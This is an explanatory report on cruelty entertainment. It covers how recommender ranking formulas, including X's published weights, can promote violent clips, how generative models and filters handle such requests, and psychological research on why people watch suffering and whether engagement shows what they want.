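# How AI systems should handle demand for entertainment built on cruelty

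## Background: what cruelty entertainment is and how AI systems supply it

Cruelty entertainment is material that people watch or play for enjoyment or excitement and whose main attraction is the suffering of a person or an animal. Roman crowds filled arenas to watch people and animals die, and bear-baiting drew paying audiences in England until Parliament banned it in 1835. Today much cruelty entertainment reaches people through software. A recommender system, which chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, determines how widely a clip of a beating spreads. A generative model, an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video on request, can describe or depict a beating that never happened. Both handle far more cases than staff could review one by one, so their developers have to decide in advance how to treat such material, and for that they need a definition that works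 on awkward cases.

### What counts as cruelty entertainment

Philosophers usually define cruelty as something one party does to another. Shklar (1982), in *Putting Cruelty First*, described it as the "wilful inflicting of physical pain" on someone weaker in order to cause distress and fear. According to Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, the standard definition is broader: the deliberate infliction of suffering. Mayes thinks this definition appeals to us because we abhor cruelty, and that scientists would do better with a different one.

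Neither version applies directly to entertainment, because the audience doesn't inflict the suffering, and sometimes nobody does. A video of a man falling off a scaffold, set to comic music, has a victim and an amused audience but no tormentor. The definition used here is therefore based on what draws the audience, and it covers humiliation and terror as well as physical pain. This makes "real cruelty" slightly broader than its usual meaning, since it will include accidents.

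Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether suffering is the "main attraction". One rough test is whether the item's usual audience would be just as happy if everything but the suffering were cut. A war report that showed only bodies would no longer inform anyone. *King Lear* cut down to the blinding of Gloucester would give playgoers almost nothing of what they came for, although suffering runs through the whole play. Readers of most crime fiction want to know who did it, and the violence alone wouldn't tell them. A compilation of people getting hurt would lose nothing, because it already contains only the suffering.

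A boxing match is the hardest of the usual test cases because the pain is real and some spectators come for it. But fans also follow skill and rivalry, and a bout that ends on points with little damage is still a proper fight, so the match as a whole doesn't meet the definition. A loop of the losing boxer lying unconscious does, even though it comes from the same broadcast. Anyone who believes the crowd comes mainly for the damage will classify the match differently, and no definition can settle that disagreement because it is about why audiences watch.

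Horror films mostly depend on dread and on the hope that somebody escapes. Without the build-up, the killings would bore most viewers. A few films consist largely of drawn-out torture, and those count as cruelty entertainment, even though the actors don't suffer what their characters do.

A prank that humiliates a stranger is clearly cruelty entertainment, because the audience is meant to laugh at the stranger's distress. Shklar's definition would exclude it because the pain is not physical. If the "stranger" is secretly an actor, the humiliation is faked, and the audience may have no way to tell.

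A news clip of a killing is reporting when it airs in a bulletin, but the same clip becomes cruelty entertainment when someone reposts it as a joke with a laughing caption. Whether something is cruelty entertainment therefore depends on its presentation as well as its content, and software that classifies the images alone will mislabel either the report or the joke. Some viewers will open the joke post out of morbid curiosity, an interest in seeing or learning about death, violence or harm that need not involve enjoying it. Their motives matter a good deal later in this report, but they do not change whether the post is cruelty entertainment.

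### Real or simulated, caused or recorded

This report distinguishes real cruelty from simulated cruelty. Real cruelty is suffering that happened to an actual person or animal. Simulated cruelty is suffering that people act, write, animate or play in a game, or that an AI system generates, with no real victim in the scene. The boxer, the prank's target and the dead man in the news clip are real victims, while the characters in the horror film are not. Simulated cruelty can still involve a real person. The torture in a fabricated video of a real woman never happened, but she may still have a serious complaint about the video.

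The second distinction, which applies only to real suffering, is between suffering caused for an audience, as in the prank, and suffering that was merely recorded and would have happened anyway, as when a security camera captures a traffic accident. Without an audience for the prank, there is no reason to humiliate the next stranger. The accident would happen even if nobody watched the recording, so the remaining concern is the victim's interest in not being a spectacle. Some cases fall between the two. A killer who streams an attack may have wanted the victim dead regardless of the audience, but also wanted viewers. And once recorded accidents earn money, someone may start causing them.

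### How a recommender turns behaviour into a ranking

When a user opens a feed, the recommender first gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at some 1,700 posts for X's For You timeline, partly from accounts that the user follows and partly from accounts that the user does not. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply, click, report it and so on, and how long the user will look. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

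score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted probability, or a predicted quantity such as seconds of viewing, and each w is the weight for that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

X (2026) gives this formula in the notes to its published code. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, in the New York Times, describes an internal TikTok document that gives a formula of the same form. The simplified equation, as Gizmodo reproduced it, has four terms: likes, comments, playtime and whether the user plays the video at all. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses more than a hundred prediction models, including ones for clicks and for time spent watching a video, and combines their outputs into a "relevance score".

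The probabilities are forecasts. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. They also note that, because the terms are simply added, a strong prediction for one kind of reaction can make up for the near absence of another. They were studying misinformation, but the same arithmetic applies to footage of a beating.

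X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, by the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 0.4 for a click on the post and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, also lists 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented predictions for one imaginary user.

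| Predicted reaction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's clip of a beating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 2% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Click | 0.4 | 5% → 0.020 | 30% → 0.120 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 3 s → 0.012 | 40 s → 0.160 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| Score | | 0.132 | 0.343 |

The clip outscores the photo even though its predicted likes are a fifth of the photo's. Most of its score comes from predicted clicking and looking, which a user can do without approving of the clip. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the clip's score to 0.257, still well above the photo's. The photo would rank higher if the predicted chance that this user will report the clip rose from one in five thousand to roughly one in a thousand. X gives that chance a large weight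 because reports are rare, and the weight does not apply to the number of reports the post has already received.

X's ranking formula now counts viewing time, but the version first released in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, apparently did not consider whether a user would pause over a post. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the omission in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, arguing that rewarding such signals amplifies things people cannot help staring at, even if they would never share them. Cruel content is an obvious candidate for this kind of amplification.

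After ranking posts by score, X runs a separate filter that removes posts with labels such as spam, violence or gore. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, this filter can also put a post behind a notice that the user taps through, and it applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user does not follow. It is harder to find out how posts get these labels. Bekavac and Mayer audited X's 2025 code and found 13 points where the running system depended on models, label lists or settings missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The 2026 release added the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the code a platform publishes is the code it runs.

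### How a generative model arrives at an answer

A generative model produces new content instead of ranking existing posts. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of text, images or video, adjusting its internal numbers until it can predict the next word of a passage or turn random noise into a picture that fits a caption. Such collections include war memoirs, horror novels and court reports. A model trained on them can usually describe suffering competently, but this stage of training doesn't determine when it should do so.

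Further training changes which answers are likely. People, or another model working from written criteria, compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This teaches a model to write a battle scene for a novelist, tone down a killing for a child and decline to depict the torture of a user's real neighbour. The training produces tendencies, so two users with nearly identical requests can get different answers.

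The developer's written policy guides the comparisons during training, and the company that deploys the model can add its own instructions at the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A homework app might ban graphic violence entirely, while a service for novelists might allow it. A company can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, but retraining the model takes much longer.

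Filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user. A filter typically scores content for a category such as graphic violence and blocks anything above a threshold set by the developer. A stricter threshold blocks more cruel content, but also more harmless material, such as history essays. Checking the output is especially important for pictures and video, because an innocent request sometimes produces a gruesome result.

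### Choosing and making

Recommenders and generative models increasingly share technology. X built its ranking model on the architecture of Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, and Bekavac and Mayer found that X also uses Grok to moderate and annotate posts. But a recommender chooses among existing content for a user who has typically requested nothing and only opened the app, while a generative model makes something new because somebody requested it.

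A recommender can create demand that nobody had expressed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which users' behaviour becomes training data for the algorithm, the algorithm determines what they see, and what they see shapes their later behaviour. Someone who has never searched for videos of beatings might pause over one in their feed. The pause raises the predicted viewing time for similar clips, so the system shows more of them, and after a few weeks the person's viewing record looks like that of someone who enjoys watching beatings. They may enjoy it by then, but nobody can tell from the record alone whether they did before the system began recommending the clips.

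Users of a generative model at least make a request in words, and they may also give a purpose, such as writing a scene for a novel or frightening a classmate with a picture. Users can lie about their purpose, and many give none. If a recommender passes over a clip, the clip stays on the platform and its victim has still suffered, whereas a generative model's refusal means that particular clip isn't made, though in most cases it would have had no actual victim. A feed of AI-generated video combines the two situations, since one person asks for a clip and a recommender then offers it to thousands who didn't.

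### Whose interests, and which responses

Victims have the most obvious stake. They include the person or animal in the footage and anyone who might be harmed to make the next video. Viewers have an interest in choosing their own entertainment, but also in not coming across a killing unexpectedly and in not becoming someone they would rather not be. Third parties include the relatives of the dead and anyone a viewer might treat worse after watching. These interests can conflict over a single reposted clip. A dead man's family may want it taken down, the people laughing at it want it left up, and an investigator may need it as evidence.

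Developers have six responses available:

- Supply: show the material, or make it as the user asked.
- Adapt: provide a changed version, for instance a less graphic one, or one with an invented person in place of a real one.
- Warn: put the material behind a warning screen, a blur or notice that the user must tap to see it.
- Demote: show permitted material to fewer people without removing it.
- Refuse: decline to make the material, or to recommend it to anyone, even if it stays up for those who look for it.
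- Remove: take it off the platform altogether.

Not every system can use all six responses. A model that answers one person has no ranking in which to demote material, and a recommender can do little to adapt material that others have made. Within those limits, the questions are which response suits which material, and whose interests should take priority when victims, viewers and third parties want different things.

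## Why people watch cruelty

In book 6 of the *Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine describes how fellow students dragged his friend Alypius, a law student in Rome who detested gladiator shows, to the arena. Alypius told them that they could put his body in a seat but could not make him watch, and he sat with his eyes shut. When a man fell in the fighting and the crowd roared, curiosity overcame him. Sure that he could despise whatever he saw, he opened his eyes, and he did not look away again. According to Augustine, he enjoyed the savagery, shouted with the others, and went home with a craving to return. He later went back more eagerly than the friends who had first taken him, and he brought new people along.

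Augustine was not in the arena, and he told the story to warn readers against trusting their own strength instead of God's. But he noticed that Alypius came back for a different reason than the one that first made him open his eyes, a difference that attendance counts would not have shown.

At least five motives can keep a person watching. Suppose two men beat another man in a car park, a bystander posts forty seconds of it, and five people watch to the end. The first is curious about what happened, and a good written account might satisfy her. The second wants to learn how such attacks begin so she can prepare for danger, and would get more from a self-defence class. The third wants excitement and could have got it from a car chase. The fourth has heard that the victim robs pensioners and is glad to see him punished, but would stop being glad if it turned out to be the wrong man. The fifth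 enjoys the suffering itself. He doesn't care whether the victim is guilty, but he would enjoy the clip less if he learned that the blows didn't hurt.

Most viewers probably have a mix of these motives. The motives still differ in what would satisfy the viewer and what would spoil the clip, and psychologists have tested some of these differences by changing what people can see.

### Curiosity

Augustine distinguished curiosity from enjoyment. Later in the *Confessions* he asks what pleasure anyone could find in a mangled corpse, but observes that people run to look at one and turn pale.

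Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, tested whether people choose to look at unpleasant pictures when they could easily avoid them. In her first main study, 50 Amsterdam students saw two small pictures side by side for two seconds, then pressed a key to choose which one to see full-screen for four seconds. The unpleasant pictures were scenes of several people in a violent or deadly situation, close-ups of injuries and dead bodies, or pictures of threatening animals. The alternative was something neutral, such as a household object, in half of the 60 trials and another unpleasant picture in the other half.

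Students may have picked the violent scenes only because more was happening in them, so in the second study another 50 students chose between closely matched pictures, and half of the alternatives were pleasant. In the third, 73 students chose from short written descriptions, such as firemen carrying a dead woman or friends carrying a smiling friend. The table gives the share of trials in which students chose the unpleasant picture.

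| Unpleasant picture and its alternative | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent scene or neutral picture | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Close-up of injury or neutral picture | 43% | 36% | 35% |
| Threatening animal or neutral picture | 35% | 39% | not tested |
| Violent scene or pleasant picture | not tested | 43% | 47% |
| Close-up of injury or pleasant picture | not tested | 35% | 32% |
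| Threatening animal or pleasant picture | not tested | 30% | not tested |

Students preferred violent scenes to neutral pictures, although the 58% in the second study is only weak evidence of a preference. They did not prefer close-ups of injury. A close-up is roughly what remains when an editor cuts everything except the suffering, which was the rough test for cruelty entertainment. A picture of a severed hand raises fewer questions than one of people standing around a body, which makes viewers wonder who the people are and what happened. Oosterwijk suggests that students may have wanted the answers.

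Even so, students chose the injury over a neutral picture more than a third of the time. Their choices varied widely, from some who never chose an unpleasant picture to others who always did. All had volunteered after a warning that the material might shock them, so the most squeamish people were probably not in the sample.

Students who chose more pictures of a given kind usually rated that kind as more interesting, but generally not as any less unpleasant. Oosterwijk relates this to the distinction between "wanting", the pull towards something, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated the two in rats. Animals that had lost almost all their dopamine stopped seeking food, but still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when sugar touched their tongues. Pressing on a bruise is a familiar example of the opposite, wanting without liking. Oosterwijk, Snoek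 and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, scanned people's brains while they made choices like these, and found activity in regions that also support ordinary curiosity and the pursuit of rewards. This is what we would expect from wanting, though a scan can't rule out that some people also enjoyed themselves.

Laboratory pictures are mild compared with the videos the Islamic State released in 2014 of the beheading of two American journalists. Sarah Redmond and her colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, were already following a representative sample of US adults after the Boston Marathon bombing, so in spring 2015 they could ask who had watched. Their 2019 article covers 3,294 people, but summaries of it disagree on how many watched. *A new study has investigated who watched the ISIS beheading videos* (Young, 2019) reports that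 about 20% watched part of a video and another 5% watched at least one to the end. UC Irvine's press release, *People who watch beheading videos are motivated by fear of terrorism* (2019), reports that about one in five watched at least part. *Who views graphic media and why?* (Redmond, 2017), an earlier version of the analysis, includes the counts: of 3,341 people, 656 watched part and 163 watched all. Together these are about a quarter of the sample, so the press release probably repeated the figure for people who watched only part.

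Even a quarter overestimates how many people chose to see the uncut footage. Redmond coded the answers of 350 people who had started a video and stopped, and 37% of them said they watched because it was on the news, where broadcasters showed only edited excerpts. She also coded the answers of 139 people who said they had watched everything. Of these, 55% wanted information or wanted to check that the video was real, and 24% were curious. Some gave emotional or religious reasons, and a few watched because somebody asked them to, but enjoyment was not among the themes.

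Few people would admit to enjoying a beheading, even in an anonymous survey, and Redmond notes that some answers may be explanations people came up with afterwards. These videos were also major news, which makes them a poor guide to why someone watches a compilation of street beatings. But curiosity is a motive for lighter material too. *Most people listen to true crime podcasts to learn* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most true-crime listeners want information, while people with certain antisocial traits tend to listen for relaxation or entertainment.

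If curiosity is a wish to close a gap in one's knowledge, hiding something can make people more curious about it. Redmond and Silver warn that news organisations may advertise a gruesome video by repeatedly mentioning it while refusing to show it.

### Preparing for danger

Some psychologists think morbid curiosity exists because it is useful. The behavioural scientist Coltan Scrivner makes this case in his 2025 book, *Morbidly Curious*. As Kirkus Reviews summarises it, learning about a threat is worthwhile when it carries little risk, and films and news stories let people do so safely. The central idea is plausible, since an animal that never looked at what had killed its neighbour would be less likely to survive, though Publishers Weekly called the book "scattershot".

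The survey of beheading videos gives this idea some support, because people who were more afraid of terrorism were more likely to watch. The researchers had measured that fear in autumn 2013, months before the videos existed. According to Redmond, each extra point on the fear scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of watching, and each additional violent event in a person's past with about 13% higher odds. Men, Christians, unemployed people and heavy television viewers were also more likely to watch. A past diagnosis of anxiety or depression made no clear difference.

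It is harder to say what the frightened viewers learned. A beheading in Syria teaches an office worker in Ohio almost nothing about staying alive. If watching had prepared these viewers, they might have worried less, but Young reports that a year after the 2015 survey they were more distressed and more afraid of the future than those who had not watched, even after the researchers allowed for earlier distress and fear. Some unmeasured difference between the two groups could explain that. But *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) describes a similar cycle across several disasters and attacks, in which people who followed one event heavily became more distressed and worried, and then followed the next one more heavily. This looks more like repeatedly checking for danger than preparing for it.

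Oosterwijk's results for animal pictures are also a problem for the theory. Sharks and snakes are threats, yet students mostly chose not to view them. A defender could reply that everybody already knows to avoid sharks, while violent people are harder to predict and so worth more study. This may be right, but if the theory can explain both results, it doesn't predict much.

Fear and curiosity are respectable reasons to watch cruelty, and so is bearing witness. Holman and colleagues note that people who share an identity with the victims may feel compelled to do this. People who watch for this reason may well hate the whole experience.

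### Excitement, and whether violence adds to enjoyment

Watching violence makes hearts beat faster, and some people like the feeling. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann argued that bodily arousal fades slowly, so leftover arousal from a frightening scene intensifies the relief that follows. On this account, the suffering on screen is a way to produce arousal, and a roller coaster could have a similar effect. Holman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who seek strong sensations reported more enjoyment of graphic media violence, as did men, aggressive people and people with less empathy. But in Oosterwijk's studies, students who found the unpleasant pictures more intense were no more likely to choose them, so excitement does not explain much of what she observed.

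For *The Role of Graphic and Sanitized Violence in the Enjoyment of Television Dramas* (2009), Andrew Weaver and Barbara Wilson edited episodes of five programmes into versions with graphic violence, sanitized violence and no violence, and showed each of about 400 people one version. Viewers enjoyed the non-violent versions most, although producers often assume that audiences enjoy violence for its own sake. Weaver's 2011 review of earlier research found that violence made people more likely to select a programme but made them enjoy it less, a pattern that resembles wanting without liking.

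Research on video games has found something similar. In *The Motivating Role of Violence in Video Games* (2009), Andrew Przybylski, Richard Ryan and Scott Rigby reported two surveys and four experiments. For one experiment, they altered a shooting game so that some players killed opponents in the usual bloody way, while others tagged opponents, who then floated into the air. Across the six studies, enjoyment depended mostly on whether players felt capable and free to make their own choices, and violent content added little. Players with aggressive personalities preferred violent games but did not reliably enjoy them more.

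In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger (2018) had 216 students play *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* for ten minutes. Some fought off the police, and others competed in a triathlon in the game. On a five-point scale, the students who fought rated their enjoyment 3.06 on average and those who did the triathlon rated theirs 2.84, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

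The popularity of violent dramas and games is therefore weak evidence that the public likes to see suffering. But none of these experiments used entertainment built on cruelty. A crime drama still has a story if the violence is removed, while a compilation of beatings has no other content. So the results do not show that people who seek out such compilations would be just as happy with something else.

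### Seeing someone get what they deserve

A cinema audience will cheer when the villain falls off a roof, though it would be horrified to see the hero tortured. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006), Tania Singer and her colleagues tested 32 volunteers for this reaction. Each volunteer played a money game against two actors, one who played fairly and one who cheated, and then lay in a scanner while both actors received painful shocks. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in brain areas linked to empathy. When the cheat was in pain, this activity dropped in the men, and an area linked to reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. The women showed no such rise in reward activity. The sample was small, so the difference between the sexes may not be reliable.

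Satisfaction of this kind depends on believing that the victim deserved it, and online that belief often comes from a caption. The same forty-second clip from the car park can be captioned "thief gets caught" or "gang attacks father of two". An uploader who wants viewers can pick the first whether or not it is true, and viewers who would have felt sick may then feel that justice was done.

Contempt for a victim may instead make people more willing to harm without making them enjoy it more. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes an experiment from the same research group in which some participants first learned to think badly of insects and others to think well of them. The first group went on to kill more insects, or believed they had, but did not enjoy it more. This is only weak evidence about punishment, because nobody thinks insects are guilty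 of anything.

### Pleasure in suffering itself

Everyday sadism is the enjoyment of others' suffering in people without a clinical disorder. Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers torture anyone, so Buckels, Jones and Paulhus used insects in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs and let them choose one of four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill dropped live pill bugs into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. The bugs' names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie) were written on their cups. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from the blades.

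About 27% of the students chose to kill and another 27% chose to help, so more than half were willing to take part, though many presumably just preferred it to the toilets. The experiment is informative because the students also answered a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score, even after the researchers controlled for fear of bugs and for related traits such as psychopathy. High scorers who killed also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who did not. Among low scorers, killing made no difference to pleasure.

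In a second study, 71 students played a reaction game in which they could blast a losing opponent with noise, though the opponent never blasted them. Some had to earn each blast by counting letters in meaningless text. Several unpleasant traits predicted blasting when it took no extra work, but only sadism predicted a willingness to work for it. This is good evidence that sadistic people have an appetite for cruelty, since people rarely do dull work for something they don't want.

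These results do not apply directly to audiences. The students took part themselves, and Lobbestael and colleagues distinguish this direct sadism from vicarious sadism, which is enjoying pain that someone else inflicts. Also, the pleasure score in the insect study was an average of "happy", "excited" and "aroused", so it cannot fully separate pleasure in suffering from excitement.

Greitemeyer and colleagues came closer to studying viewing itself by showing 242 people trailers for three games: the violent *Mortal Kombat X*; *Splatoon*, in which players shoot ink; and *The Sims 4*, a household simulation. Sadism scores correlated with liking the violent trailer (0.34), but not with liking the *Splatoon* trailer (0.02), and correlated slightly negatively with liking the *Sims* trailer (−0.14). On average, people liked the violent trailer least. How long they watched it was almost unrelated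 to how much they liked it (0.08).

It would be useful to know how many people enjoy suffering. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a figure of around 7% of student samples, but it has several weaknesses:

- Students are not the general public, and people probably understate such feelings on a questionnaire.
- High scorers do not always behave like sadists when they get the chance.
- The questionnaires produce a sliding score, so any percentage depends on where researchers draw the line. In Greitemeyer's trailer study the average was 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone a full standard deviation above that scored about 2.4, which is still on the "disagree" side of the middle.
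- The questions may not measure enjoyment very well. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025), participants read short accounts of people coming to harm. Scores on a widely used sadism questionnaire correlated 0.37 and 0.44 with willingness to do similar harm, but only 0.13 and 0.22 with feeling good while reading.

The last problem is the most serious for a question about audiences, because the answer depends on what people feel. Some people clearly enjoy others' suffering. They are probably a minority, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many there are.

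### Who visits gore sites

Gore sites specialise in graphic footage of real death, injury and mutilation, usually with little or no moderation. In *Gore and Violent Extremism*, a report for the research network VOX-Pol, Fisher and Bradley (2025) examined 24 of these sites and counted about a million visits a month from the United Kingdom, mainly by young men. Human Digital's *Online harms affect youth* (2026) puts the worldwide average for 2026 above 24 million visits a month. A small number of regular visitors could account for many of these visits.

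Human Digital's *Visits to Gore Sites Driven by Searches for Graphic Footage* estimates that 82% of visitors are male and that the typical visitor is between 25 and 34. About 51% arrive directly, by typing an address or following a link, 40% come through search engines and 7.4% through social media. These figures miss teenagers who come across gore in a feed without looking for it. On the most visited site, 37% of visitors had been on a pornography site immediately before, according to Human Digital's analysis of referrals. Fisher and Bradley found that pornography also dominates the advertising on gore sites, so some of those visitors may have clicked on a link out of habit or by accident, and others may have been looking for another kind of arousal.

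Traffic to gore sites rises with the news. ASIS's *Gore, Propaganda, and Radicalization Overlap in Extremely Accessible Sites, Researchers Find* quotes the VOX-Pol finding that monthly UK visits to the two most popular sites grew by at least 226% between March 2020 and March 2024, apparently because of footage from the war between Israel and Hamas. When a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, visits to 21 gore sites rose by 110% over two days and were back to normal by 12 September. That rise was too brief to reflect a change in people's appetite for cruelty, so most of the extra visitors were probably curious about the killing. The regular visitors are harder to explain, and traffic data don't show what they enjoy.

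One popular site had a thread devoted to Kirk's killing. Human Digital found footage of the shooting there, but also eyewitness accounts, copied news articles and details about the suspect, much of which would interest someone who only wanted to know what had happened. The thread also had a poll on whether Kirk deserved it, and 2,240 of the 5,820 people who answered said yes. Some of them may have enjoyed the footage as a punishment, and others may have voted out of political dislike without enjoying it.

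## Whether clicks and viewing time show what people want

A company whose recommender promotes a clip of a beating can defend itself with a short argument:

1. People watch the clip.
2. If people watch something, they want it.
3. Showing people what they want serves them.

So the feed serves its users by showing them the clip. Any company that ranks posts by predicted clicks and viewing time, and believes this gives users a better feed, relies on something like this argument, though few would put it this bluntly.

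The second premise depends on what "want" means. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's actions. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked, and a reflective preference is what they would want after considering the relevant facts. The three can differ even for a single clip. A woman who stares at the car-park beating for forty seconds has revealed a preference for it. If a researcher then asked her, she might say she would rather not see such things. If she later learned that the police needed someone to identify the attackers, she might be glad she had watched. Platforms record actions constantly, ask for opinions occasionally, and can only guess what a user would want on reflection.

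### How violent footage reaches teenagers

The first premise, "people watch it," rests on viewing time, which only measures how long a clip stayed on the screen. Many apps start a video before the user has decided to watch it, so the user may spend some of that time working out what the clip is or looking for the button that hides it. The premise also suggests that people went looking for the clip, which teenagers, at least, seldom do.

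Dodge, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Young Canadians' Exposure to Authentic Violent & Gore Content Online*, surveyed 1,007 Canadians aged 13 to 18 in January 2026 and found that 85% had seen real violence or gore online. This broad category included physical fights, which 73% had seen, and murders, which 39% had seen. Of the 859 who had seen any such material, 7% had searched for it, while 33% said an app, game or website had shown or recommended it to them. When asked why they had looked, 45% said it "just showed up", 20% were curious about what they would see, and 15% were trying to learn about an issue.

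The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed 10,387 teenagers in England and Wales on similar questions for *What role does social media play in violence affecting young people?* (2024).

| | Canada, 2026 | England and Wales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13–18 | 13–17 |
| What counted | Any real violence or gore, at any time | Violence among people they knew, friends of friends or locals, in the past year |
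| Had seen it | 85% | 70% |
| Of those, had searched for it | 7% | 6% |
| Of those, had it shown or promoted by a platform | 33% | 25% |
| Of those, had it directly from another person | 29% | 35% |

The Canadian survey covered footage of wars and of the Charlie Kirk shooting, while the British researchers told teenagers to leave out anything from the news. This probably explains much of the gap between 85% and 70%. The share who had searched is almost the same in both surveys despite the different definitions, so the wording is unlikely to explain that figure. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), a survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers, the share who had seen violence was again 70%, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Violence Affecting Children* (2025).

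Still, the low search figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Teenagers don't search for most of what a feed shows them, including videos they love but would never have thought to look for. Neither survey gives a comparable figure for football clips or music videos.

The Canadian teenagers' feelings are more informative. Among those who had seen violence or gore, 59% reported negative emotions and 37% reported shock or surprise. Only 1% reported positive emotions, and 1% said that the material entertained them. These reactions don't quite settle whether they wanted to see it, because a person who watches war footage to understand the war expects to feel awful. The most direct evidence comes from asking how often they would like to see such material, to which 69% said less often than now, 13% as often, and 4% more often. More of them wanted to see it more often than had reported positive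 emotions, so a few presumably wanted it for some reason other than pleasure.

Their behaviour would give a recommender very little evidence of this, because a teenager who watches and then scrolls on leaves the same record whether they felt horror or pleasure. After seeing the material, 39% took none of the actions on the researchers' list, which included blocking, reporting, commenting and sharing. Only 11% reported it to the platform. Among those who did not report it, 37% thought there was no need, but 32% didn't know how and 24% didn't think it would help.

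### Facebook's 2018 claim

On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published an essay called *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. He wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, people engaged more, on average, with posts as they got closer to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released a Facebook email that reproduces the essay.

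Zuckerberg attributed the finding to "our research" and gave no figures, sample or survey questions. The data are internal, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect was or how many users disliked what they had clicked on. His examples were revealing photographs that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech, and he named clickbait and misinformation as the company's main concern. He wrote that the pattern held in almost every category of content. That would presumably include violence, where Facebook's rules at the time banned posts that celebrated other people's suffering, but he gave no example involving violence.

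There is still some reason to believe Facebook's chief executive. The company earned its money from engagement, so he had little to gain by inventing evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what users like. But he did have a reason to compare the pattern with cable news and a century of tabloids, because the comparison attributes it to human nature and draws attention away from the ranking formula.

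If people engage more with more shocking posts, the most engaging posts that a platform permits will always be just below the limit, wherever the limit is. This would happen even if being nearly forbidden did not itself attract people. Zuckerberg concluded that moving the limit would not help, and that Facebook should instead show borderline posts to fewer people.

On a call with reporters the same day, he repeated the claim about engagement but left out the part about users disliking the posts. According to Facebook's (2018) transcript, he also said that people are "better judges of what they want to see than we are". He was introducing new settings for users at the time, so he did not contradict himself if he meant that people judge well when they choose a setting and less well when they click.

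The word "like" weakens his claim as a test of the second premise. A reader may dislike a photograph of a famine and still be glad the feed included it. Finding out whether people want such posts requires asking them that question directly.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that each user followed. The users read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like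 it.

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so only the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets can reflect the algorithm's selection. The researchers measured that difference in standard deviations, based on how much the answers varied among the newest tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility between political sides (0.24). They made readers angrier (0.27), though also slightly happier (0.12), and left them feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but users in this study said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18).

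Milli and colleagues then worked out what each user would have seen if tweets had been ranked by stated preference. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's selection, and happier. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side.

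Asking people what they want may therefore remove only the cruelty that bothers them. Someone who says he wants less violence in his feed might still say yes to a clip captioned "thief gets caught". This is a guess by analogy, because the study was about political hostility, and a sneering tweet differs too much from footage of a killing for the effect sizes to carry over.

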